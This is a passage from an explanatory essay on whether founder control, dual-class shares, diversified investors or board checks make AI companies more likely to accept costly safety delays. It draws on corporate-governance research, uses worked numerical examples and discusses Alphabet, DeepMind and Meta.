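A controlling stake of 5% is plausible. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) approved a plan for non-voting stock that would have let Zuckerberg sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of the equity. Without the plan, he needed at least 12.8%. The company dropped it in 2017 when faced with a shareholder lawsuit, but Meta's new plan for a non-voting class could make such a small controlling stake possible again. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the rules at more than 80% of dual-class companies would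 let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) argues that the case for protection weakens with time, because a founder's special skills matter less as the years pass while the costs of an irremovable controller grow. The controller has little reason to give up the extra votes even when they have become harmful. The paper proposes a sunset, a rule that ends the unequal votes after perhaps ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected to the controller choose to extend them.

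### What unequal votes have been worth to shareholders

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reject both the worry about the wedge and the remedy. They say no controller tries less hard because their stake has fallen from 51% to 45%. Even controllers with 15% usually have most of their wealth and reputation tied up in the company, and stakes often shrink because founders give shares to charity.

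The point about 51% and 45% is correct, but it doesn't contradict Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula. The limit in the example rises only from $196 million to $222 million when the founder's stake falls from 51% to 45%, but it triples when the stake falls from 45% to 15%. The point about personal wealth is a good reason to expect founders to avoid losses that could ruin the company. It is a weaker reason to expect them to avoid smaller losses, since a decision that costs the company 1% of its value costs the founder at most 1% of their wealth.

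Sonnenfeld and Tian argue against sunsets by citing the ten dual-class companies that performed best over the past two decades. More than half have controllers who stayed for over 20 years, and all these controllers did better after their first decade than during it. This is weak evidence, because a list of the ten best performers leaves out controllers who stayed for 20 years and did badly. They also note that the worst corporate collapses, including Theranos and FTX, happened almost entirely at single-class or private companies. But founders controlled both companies, and Elizabeth Holmes had about 99% of the votes at Theranos through shares with 100 votes each.

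Sonnenfeld and Tian are more moderate than their tone suggests. They concede that dual-class shares are wrong for most companies, and describe the results as a "barbell," with great successes at one end and disasters at the other. Their warning signs include infirm founders who refuse to leave, controllers who treat the company's money as their own, and spending on glamorous projects far from the main business. These mostly hurt shareholders or the company, and the warning signs don't include harm to the public.

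Adams and Ferreira found no clear answer about company value in broader samples. The study in their review that best supports Bebchuk and Kastiel matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had market values about 14% higher relative to their assets. The premium became a discount from the seventh year, mainly at companies where the wedge between voting rights and equity ownership had widened. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium.

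Adams and Ferreira point out that this evidence is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that a founder's vision loses value with age. Investors may have been so eager to buy into certain companies that the founders could demand both a high price and extra votes. Another study in the review found that ordinary shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. The higher return could reflect the founders' skill or compensate shareholders for the risk of mistreatment.

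The closest thing to an experiment came in 1934, when Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares. Share prices fell slightly at companies that had used them since their founding and rose at companies that had adopted them later. This fits the idea that unequal votes help some companies early on, although the late adopters were not necessarily old companies.

### Alphabet, Waymo and DeepMind

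Defenders of founder control in AI have most reason to cite Alphabet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) credits Google's successful listing in 2004 with showing other founders that investors would accept dual-class shares. In a letter to shareholders dated December 31, 2011, Page and Brin wrote that they wanted to keep the structure because technology products often need years of investment. They noted that Google's Android software had taken three years to reach its first phone and about three more to catch on.

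Google started working on self-driving cars in 2009, in the project that became Waymo, and bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. Sonnenfeld and Tian say that analysts pressed Alphabet for years to cut such "science projects" and that the founders, protected by their votes, ignored them. In November 2022, for example, the hedge fund TCI publicly asked Alphabet to reduce Waymo's losses dramatically. Under a ten-year sunset, other shareholders would have decided whether Page and Brin kept control in August 2014, seven months after the DeepMind purchase.

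It is harder to say whether the projects needed that protection. General Motors, which has one vote per share, stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But Ford, whose founding family has 40% of the votes through special shares, gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Amazon, which has no controlling founder, bought the robotaxi company Zoox in 2020 and kept paying for it through years of losses. Google's extremely profitable search business would have made long projects easier to afford under any owner.

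Treating Alphabet as a model also relies partly on hindsight. In 2014, a search company's purchase of a laboratory with almost nothing to sell could easily have looked like one of the glamorous projects far from the main business that Sonnenfeld and Tian warn about. Investors would have had to tell a good vision from a bad one before seeing the results, which is the problem Goshen and Hamdani started from.

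The founders' patience sped up progress in AI, but it does not show that they would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. DeepMind's attempt to become more independent is more relevant to that question, because Alphabet would have had to give up some control over a technology that Sundar Pichai considered key to the company's future.

DeepMind's senior managers negotiated for years for a separate legal structure. They feared leaving powerful AI under the control of a single company, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. These accounts are second-hand, and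 Singh's relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Page and Brin left their executive jobs in December 2019, so Pichai was running Alphabet when the talks ended. But the two founders still had a majority of the votes and could have insisted on a different outcome. Their failure to do so does not prove that they were indifferent to risk, since an independent DeepMind would still have needed a great deal of money and might have been less closely supervised rather than safer. Still, the founders did not give DeepMind the safeguard its leaders had asked for, even though other shareholders could not remove them.

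Neither founder has said much publicly about catastrophic risk. The best first-hand source is Alphabet's founders' letter of April 2018, in which Brin called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime. He mentioned safety concerns ranging from science-fiction fears about sentient machines to checking the performance of self-driving cars. The *New York Times* reported that in a February 2025 memo, Brin told Google's AI staff that the "final race" to human-level AI was under way and recommended working 60 hours a week.

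Page's views are known mainly second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded an organization that campaigns on AI risk, described an argument between Page and Musk at a party in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's telling, Page said that digital minds were the natural next step in evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people did not try to stop or enslave them. He mainly worried that fear of AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. This is one person's recollection, and Page may have changed his mind since. If it is accurate, Page might have thought a six-month delay would hurt the world as well as Alphabet, and his votes would have protected that judgment just as they protected DeepMind's budget.

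## How much of a catastrophe's cost founders and diversified investors bear

A founder with most of their wealth in one company has a strong reason to avoid anything that could ruin it, including an AI catastrophe. But the company would be a small part of what the catastrophe destroyed, and the founder has little financial reason to prevent the other losses.

### Externalities and limited liability

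An externality is a cost that a business imposes on outsiders without paying them for it. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, cites the economist Arthur Pigou's 1920 example of factory smoke in London. Factories could have made their chimneys almost smokeless, but they spent too little on this because other people paid for the extra laundry, the damaged buildings and the additional lighting. The traditional remedy is a Pigouvian tax equal to the harm, so that a factory installs a cleaner chimney whenever the chimney costs less than the damage.

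Lawsuits can have a similar effect, since a company that must compensate its victims has a reason not to harm them. But courts often make companies pay for only part of the harm. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of aggressive opioid marketing, where the cost of addiction and overdoses can far exceed the drug company's liability.

Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, even if the company loses every lawsuit. Victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or other investments. Suppose the law makes a company worth $1.5 trillion pay for all the harm it does. If an accident does $1 trillion of harm, the owners bear all of it. If it does $10 trillion, they bear 15%, and if it does $30 trillion, they bear 5%. Any harm beyond $1.5 trillion costs them nothing, so the threat of lawsuits is least effective against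 the largest accidents.

### A delay that costs $40 billion

Now suppose that this company is considering the six-month delay. Waiting would cost it $40 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%. Humanity would survive the catastrophe, but the company would be worthless, and other listed companies would lose $30 trillion, a quarter of their combined value of $120 trillion. (All these numbers are invented.)

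The decision affects a founder who owns 14% of the company and nothing else, and an investor who owns 1% of every listed company, including this one.

| | Founder | Diversified investor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the delay's cost | $5.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $210 billion | $315 billion |
| Expected saving from the delay | $0.42 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Cut in risk needed for the delay to pay | About 2.7 points | About 0.13 points |

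The delay is good for shareholders as a whole, because it costs them $40 billion and saves them 0.2% of $31.5 trillion, or $63 billion. The investor gets 1% of that gain, but the founder pays $5.6 billion to save an expected $420 million.

More generally, suppose someone owns a fraction *a* of the AI company and a fraction *b* of every other listed company. The delay makes that person richer on average if

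*p* > *C* / (*V* + (*b*/*a*)*L*)

Here *p* is the reduction in risk, *C* is the cost of the delay, *V* is the value of the AI company, and *L* is what the other companies would lose. For the founder, *b* is zero, and the condition becomes *p* > *C*/*V*, which doesn't depend on the size of the founder's stake. For a founder with 5%, the delay would cost $2 billion and save $150 million, and the founder would need the same 2.7-point reduction to justify it. The wedge that Bebchuk and Kastiel emphasize makes no difference here unless the founder also gets private benefits or cares about other people. The result does depend on how much the founder owns of everything else.

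A hired chief executive whose wealth is mostly in the company's stock has the same threshold as the founder. Dispersed ownership therefore helps only if diversified investors can get the chief executive to act on their interests rather than on the company's share price.

Judged on money alone, the founder's decision depends on how much they think the delay would cut the risk. They would accept it for a cut of three percentage points but not for two, so a founder who puts the entire risk at 2% would refuse even a delay that eliminated it. The investor would accept the delay in all these cases, so an error in the founder's beliefs matters far more than the same error in the investor's.

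A Pigouvian tax could change the founder's decision. If the government charged the company for the extra risk to other listed companies, releasing the model without the delay would cost it 0.2% of $30 trillion, or $60 billion, which is more than the $40 billion cost of waiting. However, to set the tax, the government would have to know that the extra risk is 0.2 points, and the company itself may not know that.

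### Founders who could spread their wealth but mostly don't

Real founders own some other assets. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2023) studied the controllers of 24 large technology companies, using data from around 2021. On average, these controllers held 65% of their personal wealth in their own company. The share was 94% for Zuckerberg, 55% for Brin and 53% for Page.

These outside assets would not make the founder much more cautious. If the $210 billion stake were 94% of the founder's wealth, the founder would have about $13 billion elsewhere. Even if the catastrophe wiped out both, the delay would have to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points for the founder to gain from it. If the stake were 53% of the founder's wealth, as Page's is, the threshold would be 1.4 points.

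Dharmapala and Khanna nevertheless see an overlooked advantage in dual-class shares, which let a founder sell stock, invest in many other companies and keep control. Such a founder would lose money when the company harmed those businesses and, unlike an index fund, could order it to stop. In their example, a controller owns 60% of one company and 7% of each of ten others. The company does $100 of damage to each of the ten, and could prevent all of it for $110. The controller's share of the prevention cost would be $66, less than the $70 they would otherwise lose on their other holdings.

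Selling down does less to align the founder of a giant AI company. If the founder in the example sold down from 14% to 4% and put the $150 billion into an index fund, the delay would still have to cut the risk by about 1.6 points to benefit the founder financially. The founder would have to sell all but about 0.28% of the company to want the 0.2-point delay for financial reasons alone. But Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula implies that a founder with that stake would let the company lose up to $36 billion for a private benefit worth $100 million. A stake small enough to align the founder with the rest of the stock market on catastrophic risk would therefore do very little to prevent ordinary self-dealing.

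Few founders use unequal votes to sell shares while keeping control. Dharmapala and Khanna found that wealth was almost as concentrated at companies with dual-class shares or similar structures (65%) as at the others (66%). They also cite a study of 142 American companies that switched to unequal votes, where the dominant shareholders' equity fell by only about 5%. Founders may be too optimistic about their own companies to sell. Keeping their shares also postpones capital gains tax, and if they hold them until death, their heirs never pay tax on the gain up to that point. Other shareholders may also want the founder to keep a large stake, because it gives the founder a reason to work hard and not to take the company's money.

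### Lost sales, conscience and extinction

The diversified investor might recover part of its share of the $40 billion. If customers who got tired of waiting took $30 billion of business to listed rivals, the investor would get back 1% of that, or $300 million. Its net cost would fall to $100 million, and the delay would be financially worthwhile if it cut the risk by as little as 0.03 points. The founder would get nothing back. The investor would recover business lost to a private company only to the extent that listed companies own that company, as Microsoft partly owns OpenAI. And if the rivals' models were just as dangerous, the delay might not reduce the risk by the assumed 0.2 points.

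An investor who owns all the rivals also gains when they compete less and charge more, at their customers' expense. Dharmapala and Khanna mostly set competition aside, but they note that their analysis applies in reverse there, so the public is better off with controllers whose wealth is all in one company. In AI the public interest is harder to identify, because weaker competition could lead to higher prices but also to less hurried development.

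Private benefits of control can make the founder even more reluctant to delay. If the delay meant losing the chance to build the first superhuman AI, and that chance was worth $1 billion to the founder, the threshold would rise from 2.7 to 3.1 points. A founder might also enjoy a reputation for being careful, which would have the opposite effect.

Moral concern could easily reverse the founder's decision. The delay leaves the founder about $5.2 billion worse off on average but prevents an expected $60 billion of losses at other companies. The founder would accept it if they valued a dollar lost by strangers at about nine cents of their own money. That takes only modest concern for others, especially since a person with $210 billion can give up $5.6 billion without noticing any change in how they live.

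Dharmapala and Khanna agree that very rich controllers might care a lot about things other than money, since an extra dollar is worth little to them. But they doubt this would solve the problem. Controllers' social goals may differ greatly from the public's, and their wealth and secure control protect them from pressure to align those goals with the public's. A founder with Page's reported views, for instance, might willingly give up billions to hasten the arrival of digital minds.

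In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the founder and the investor would both lose their lives and everything they own, so owning a slice of every company would give the investor no special reason to prevent it. The delay would still cost the founder 2.7% of their fortune, against about 0.03% for the investor, but it would also reduce the founder's own risk of dying. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, based partly on how much more workers demand for taking small risks. At that rate, a 0.2-point reduction in the chance of dying is worth $26,000, far more than 2.7% of a typical household's wealth. A founder who valued safety as highly, relative to wealth, would probably accept the delay, provided they believed the 0.2-point figure. A founder who expected AI to cure fatal diseases soon might think the delay would lead to deaths too.

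*Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large ones do, because they get the same clean air while giving up less profit. In the AI example, someone with $10,000 in a fund that held every listed company would pay about $3 for the delay and get the same reduction in the chance of dying as the founder who paid $5.6 billion.

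### The universal-owner argument

The investor in the example is a universal owner, an investor who holds a slice of nearly every listed company and so bears harm that one company does to others. The biggest index funds, which buy all the companies in a stock index, come fairly close to this. Hansen and Lott (1996) worked out the basic theory in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*. If companies affect one another's value and shareholders own all of them, the shareholders want each company to maximize the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value, and so to take harm to other companies into account.

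Writing about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2019) argues that diversified investors can have a good reason to monitor individual companies, which scholars had assumed they would not bother to do. Condon also argues that in some circumstances these investors may steer a company away from maximizing its own profit.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of risk. Diversification protects an investor when a single company fails but gives little protection against a market-wide crash, so Gordon argues that fund managers should concentrate on reducing that kind of risk. For a cautious investor, the delay in the AI example is worth more than the expected saving of $630 million, because it helps to prevent a loss that diversification cannot remove. Gordon also argues that such stewardship avoids the usual complaint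 about investors who own competing companies, which is that they hurt consumers by discouraging competition. Preventing harm to the entire economy benefits workers and consumers as well as shareholders.

Some evidence suggests that big index investors reduce harm. Dharmapala and Khanna cite a study which found that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, contacted large emitters of carbon dioxide more often. Emissions also fell at companies where the managers' stakes rose, even when a stake rose only because the company had moved between stock indices. The managers' preference for cleaner companies therefore doesn't fully explain the result. But the evidence from index moves comes only from the United States, where controlling shareholders are less common than elsewhere, and the study didn't test whether having one made a difference.

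### Why index funds might still do little

Tallarita's reply to the universal-owner argument also concerns climate change, but most of it applies to AI. Index funds have little influence over companies that somebody else controls. Among 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies, those with an insider owning more than 20% made up 61% of their total market value. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, the figure was 94%. Among frontier AI companies, Meta and SpaceX are also controlled by insiders, so index funds have little influence over them either. Dharmapala and Khanna add that an index fund cannot credibly threaten to sell, because its purpose is to hold whatever is in the index.

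Even where index funds have influence, they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A million deaths would reduce a fund's value only as much as they lowered share prices. If AI made millions of people unemployable but raised corporate profits, an index fund would gain. Index funds' portfolios are also weighted toward rich countries. Tallarita finds that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but account for only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

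Investors may also care too little about the distant future. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. If the fund discounts the future at 7% a year, roughly the return on stocks, it would pay at most $55 million in 2023. At the 2% to 3% that many experts consider right for society, the maximum rises to between $1 billion and $2 billion. If the same damage came in 2150, the maximum would be $2 million at 7% and $809 million at 2%.

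This objection is weaker for AI because many people expect the danger within years rather than generations. If the catastrophe in the example were five years away, discounting at 7% would reduce the investor's expected saving from $630 million to about $450 million, still more than the $400 million cost. If it were ten years away, the saving would be about $320 million, and the investor would turn down the delay.

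Tallarita also objects that a fund manager runs many funds whose interests conflict. He estimates that many of the index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil would lose money from a climate measure that helped the stock market as a whole. Technology funds could be in the same position over AI. If the delay reduces risk by 0.2 points, it pays only for investors whose share of the other companies is at least 62% of their share of the AI company. A fund with 1% of the AI company and 0.3% of the others would lose $400 million to avoid an expected $210 million in losses.

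The managers have even less at stake, because the money in the funds belongs to their clients. If a manager charged 0.05% a year, the $230 million that the investor gains from the delay would add $115,000 a year to the manager's fees. Investigating the safety of one frontier model could easily cost more than that.

*Fiduciary Deadlock* (Tallarita, 2023) argues that legal duties also get in the way of sacrificing one company for the good of a portfolio, because fund managers owe duties to the investors in each fund and company managers owe duties to their own shareholders. In October 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors and officers, arguing that they had breached their duties by ignoring the damage Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. His complaint, which Dharmapala and Khanna quote, said this favored the few people whose wealth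 was concentrated in Meta. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2024. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors may consider the interests of diversified investors, but the court would not compel them to do so. The court also described ways a company could bind itself to consider those interests, although at Meta this would presumably need Zuckerberg's votes.

If index funds made companies more careful, they might also make those companies attractive to less careful buyers. Dharmapala and Khanna imagine a company worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it doesn't, where the pollution costs other companies $12. Index funds would prefer that it not pollute, but a buyer who owned nothing else could pay up to $110 for the company and let it pollute. A founder with a majority of the votes could refuse to sell to such a buyer.

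Tallarita concludes that people should expect very little from index funds, and worries that relying on them could weaken support for regulation. That conclusion seems right for companies with a controlling founder. But at Microsoft or Amazon, diversified investors could in principle insist on a delay that a founder would reject on financial grounds. What these investors have asked of AI companies is a better test of the theory than what they own.

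### Emissions at listed and private companies

The oil and power industries offer some evidence on whether owners with concentrated stakes cause more harm to outsiders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predict that such owners cause less harm. In their model, each shareholder of a listed company has so little influence that they feel hardly any responsibility for what the company does, and it drifts toward amoral decisions. The owners of a private company are more likely to act on their consciences.

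Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, studied greenhouse gas emissions from private and listed American companies between 2007 and 2016. Greenhouse gases are a useful case because most of the harm falls on other people, and cutting emissions costs power companies money. They compared companies in the same industry, state and year, and adjusted for revenue, assets and debt. Private companies without a private equity owner emitted 33% less than listed ones. Among the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. These private companies also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, although this result was weaker when Shive and Forster matched each private company with a similar listed one.

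Companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed companies, even though a few people control them, so concentrated power alone doesn't seem to reduce pollution. Among listed companies, those whose chief executive also chaired the board were no cleaner than others. But companies where mutual funds owned an extra ten percentage points of the stock emitted about 10% less. This fits the universal-owner argument, but it would also fit funds choosing to buy cleaner companies.

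The difference between private and listed companies may not come from ownership either. Private companies chose to stay private, and only 21 companies in the emissions data switched between private and listed. Those 21 also emitted less while private, but Shive and Forster caution that much else changes when a company leaves the stock market. Among electric utilities, the emissions gap halved after they adjusted for the age of the generators.

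The comparison has a more basic weakness as evidence about AI founders, because carbon emissions are a steady harm that regulators measure, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen and nobody can measure how much a delay reduces the risk. Most of the private companies were also very different from Meta. The most common type of private energy company in the data was a cooperative, which has many small owners instead of a controlling founder. Its customers own it and share its profits according to how much energy each of them uses.

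## Founder overconfidence and the risk of relying on one judgment

The calculation for the $40 billion delay relied on the founder's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, but an overconfident founder thinks it would cut it by only two. The founder gains financially only if the cut is at least 2.7 points, and so refuses a delay that would have made them richer. A larger stake or better incentives would not fix this mistake.

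### Executives who hold their stock options too long

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) inferred chief executives' overconfidence from how they handled their own stock options, because asking them directly is unlikely to work. A stock option lets an executive buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Executives cannot sell these options, and their careers and much of their wealth already depend on the company. Once the share price is far above the fixed price, a prudent executive should therefore use the options and put the money elsewhere. One who keeps waiting apparently expects the price to go on rising.

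Nobody can say with much confidence how common overconfidence is among executives, because estimates vary widely. Malmendier and Tate had data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Their most conservative test, called Longholder, classes executives as overconfident if they ever kept an option until its last year, when the shares were typically worth about three and a half times the price at which the option let them buy. Of 661 chief executives, 85 (13%) met this test. Each of the other two tests classed more than half of the executives it covered as overconfident. One looked for people who repeatedly held valuable options past the fifth year, and the other for people who kept buying more of the company's stock. Another study based on options, described by the University of Iowa, put the figure at 36% to 51% each year.

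Inside information could also explain why executives wait to exercise their options. If so, waiting should be profitable, but the average executive who held options past the five-year mark beat the stock market only 46% of the time. Executives might also wait to postpone tax, but that would not lead anyone to buy extra shares.

*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) checked the Longholder test against a consulting firm's personality assessments. Longholders scored lower than other chief executives on listening, analytical skill and openness to criticism. They also seemed less able in general, so the test may partly measure low ability. Only nine of the 67 chief executives were Longholders, which is a small sample.

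### Takeovers, patents and bank loans

In Malmendier and Tate's model, a rational executive invests until the last dollar spent brings back one dollar. An executive who overestimates returns by 25% keeps investing until the last dollar brings back 80 cents, believing it brings back a dollar. This executive also thinks the stock market undervalues the company, and so dislikes selling new shares to pay for projects. The model therefore predicts that overconfident executives invest heavily when the company has cash and cut back when it doesn't. The data fit this prediction, mostly at companies that depended on selling stock.

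In this model, overconfident executives hold back because they think the market underprices new shares. If investors become equally optimistic, the shares no longer look underpriced, and the executives can raise money for everything they want to do.

Takeovers show a similar pattern. In *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The difference was largest when the target was in a different line of business and the buyer did not need outside money. The buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.90% when an overconfident chief executive announced a purchase, compared with 0.12% for others.

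Overconfidence also has benefits. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) used the same kind of test on 290 companies. After an overconfident chief executive arrived, a company's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, rose by 25% to 35%. The companies also moved in new technical directions. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that overconfident executives got more patents out of the same research budget, though only in innovative industries. Their companies' share prices swung more, but the paper found no sign of lower sales, profitability or market value.

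Galasso and Simcoe argue that ordinary executives take too few chances because research failures make them look incompetent and can get them fired. Overconfident executives underestimate the chance of failure, which offsets this fear. If they are right, overconfidence is more useful in a hired manager than in a controlling founder, who can't be dismissed and so has no such fear. But the effect of overconfidence on patents was larger where the chief executive was also chairman and president, so strong control may increase the benefits of overconfidence too. The effect was also larger in competitive industries, and AI is very competitive.

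Patents are a poor guide to what happens when a risk builds up unseen. Banks before a financial crisis are closer to the AI case, because the damage comes late and spreads to outsiders. Lin (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, describes a study with Po-Hsin Ho and two other colleagues of listed American banks from 1994 to 2009:

| | Overconfident chief executive | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
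| Yearly growth in lending, normal years | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in real estate lending, normal years | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Replaced the chief executive, crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Failed, crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

Banks with overconfident chief executives in 1997 lost heavily in the 1998 Russian crisis, yet they still tended to have overconfident chief executives before the crash of 2007.

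This evidence also counts against dispersed investors. Most large American companies have one vote per share, so most of the executives in these samples probably answered to boards that could remove them. Shareholders still let the banks' lending grow for years. Many of the replacements came after the losses, and replacing a chief executive after an AI catastrophe would be too late.

### Founders compared with hired chief executives

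*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) makes the most direct comparison, using companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American stocks. Founder CEOs used more optimistic language on Twitter and on calls with investors, and more often issued profit forecasts that turned out too high. The way they handled their stock options also suggested that they thought their companies were undervalued. Investors did not seem to know about this bias. Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence* adds that it contributed to overvaluation, which would mean that investors shared the founders' optimism instead of correcting for it.

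Other evidence is mixed. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* finds that founders in a large survey of Chinese chief executives took more risks than hired ones. But Bdaily (2021) reports that founders exaggerated less than hired chief executives when presenting forecasts to investors, possibly because founders expect to deal with the same investors for a long time. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders' companies spent more on research but made more focused acquisitions, whereas overconfident executives are especially prone to buying unrelated businesses.

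The options test is also hard to apply to people like Zuckerberg. He may keep nearly all his wealth in Meta because he is extremely confident, or only because he wants to keep his votes and postpone tax. It helps that Lee and colleagues use several measures, including founders' forecasts, which have nothing to do with keeping control.

None of these studies measured beliefs about catastrophic risk. A founder may be very optimistic about the company's share price and still be frightened of AI. Overconfidence about one's own skill is more relevant, such as a founder's belief that their team can control a model that would be dangerous in other hands. Malmendier and Tate cite psychological research suggesting that executives who pick a project themselves tend to overestimate their control over its outcome.

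### Overconfidence and workplace accidents

Two studies of overconfidence and workplace safety reach opposite conclusions. In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (2023), Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives and attributed them to heavier workloads and poor safety culture. The effect was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions, and weaker where governance was more effective or unions were stronger.

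Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found fewer workplace accidents at companies with overconfident CEOs (*Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, 2018). They argue that overconfident executives overspend on equipment and research, and that new machines are safer than old ones. The difference was largest at companies short of cash, where other executives would have cut this spending. It shrank after a 2002 law tightened oversight of American boards, which curbed the spending.

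The studies measure different things, and both findings could be correct for their own data. But Banerjee and colleagues' explanation applies poorly to AI. A new boiler usually does the same job more safely, while a new AI model is usually more capable than the last one and may be more dangerous as a result. An overconfident founder who overspends on AI would get safer products only if much of the money went to safety.

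Both studies rely on options, which may encourage carelessness because their holder gains from a high share price but loses nothing further once the price falls below the option's fixed purchase price. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, reports research that linked option pay to more product safety problems. Some behavior that looks like the result of an overconfident personality may therefore result from option pay.

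A study of chief executives who had lived through a natural disaster when young gives some support to founder control. Injuries at their companies were almost 24% lower, according to Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?*, and the difference was greater where the chief executive was powerful. Michel Magnan, one of the researchers, said that less powerful executives back down when their boards object to the cost of safety. The researchers' article in Claims Journal (2026) notes that overconfidence, by contrast, often harms safety.

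Together with Chen and colleagues' result on centralized decisions, this suggests that power magnifies an executive's existing attitude to risk. A founder-controlled company would then be safer than one whose chief executive must defer to the board if the founder is careful, and more dangerous if the founder is careless.

### One judge, a majority of five, or whoever is most optimistic

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia and released them. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate how, when several people can each take a step that affects everyone and each acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic of them decides. Harmful steps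 will therefore happen too often, even if everybody means well and their estimates are right on average.

The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Now suppose that releasing a certain AI model would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each judge sees this value plus a random error, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 1. A judge favors release if their estimate is above zero, so the error has to exceed 1, which happens with probability *p* = 16%. If any one of *N* independent judges can release the model, the chance that somebody does is

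1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five judges err independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 58%. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five make the same mistake, and the chance of that is 3%.

These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. The table adds two cases in which they are not. In one, the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the other, a shared influence, such as a market boom, raises every judge's estimate by 1, but the errors are otherwise independent.

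| Chance of a harmful release | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Everyone too optimistic by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Majority of five decides | 3% | 11% | 50% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 41% | 97% |

A controlling founder is one judge, but so is a hired chief executive, and dispersed investors don't vote on releases. The 3% figure would fit a board of five directors who each studied the model and then voted. Real directors get most of their information from the same managers, so even a good board is probably closer to 11%. That is still better than 16%, but by much less than it first appears.

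The curse arises between companies. If five companies could each release a model of this kind and one person decided at each, the chance of a harmful release would be 58%, whether those people were founders or hired executives. If a five-member board decided by majority at each company, and all 25 directors made independent errors, the chance would fall to 15%. A check on one founder therefore helps most if the other companies have checks too.

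If one of five founders wrongly holds back a safe model, customers can probably get something similar from a rival. But the caution of the other four doesn't undo one founder's mistaken release of a dangerous model. Four very careful founders and one reckless one may therefore be worse for the world than five of ordinary judgment.

Bostrom and colleagues show that judges can reduce the problem without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, each of four judges should act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. This lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead with the harmful release from about 50% to 9%. A founder who followed the rule would treat rivals' reluctance to release something similar as a reason for doubt, whereas an overconfident founder is more likely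 to treat it as an opportunity.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much deference, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession on this point. They accept that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that their principle might have done net harm in the past. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra boldness was useful. It is hard to argue that AI founders in 2026 are too deferential. The historical argument is also weaker for catastrophes, because a society may not be able to learn from one and try again, as it can after an ordinary failure.

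### Who starts an AI company

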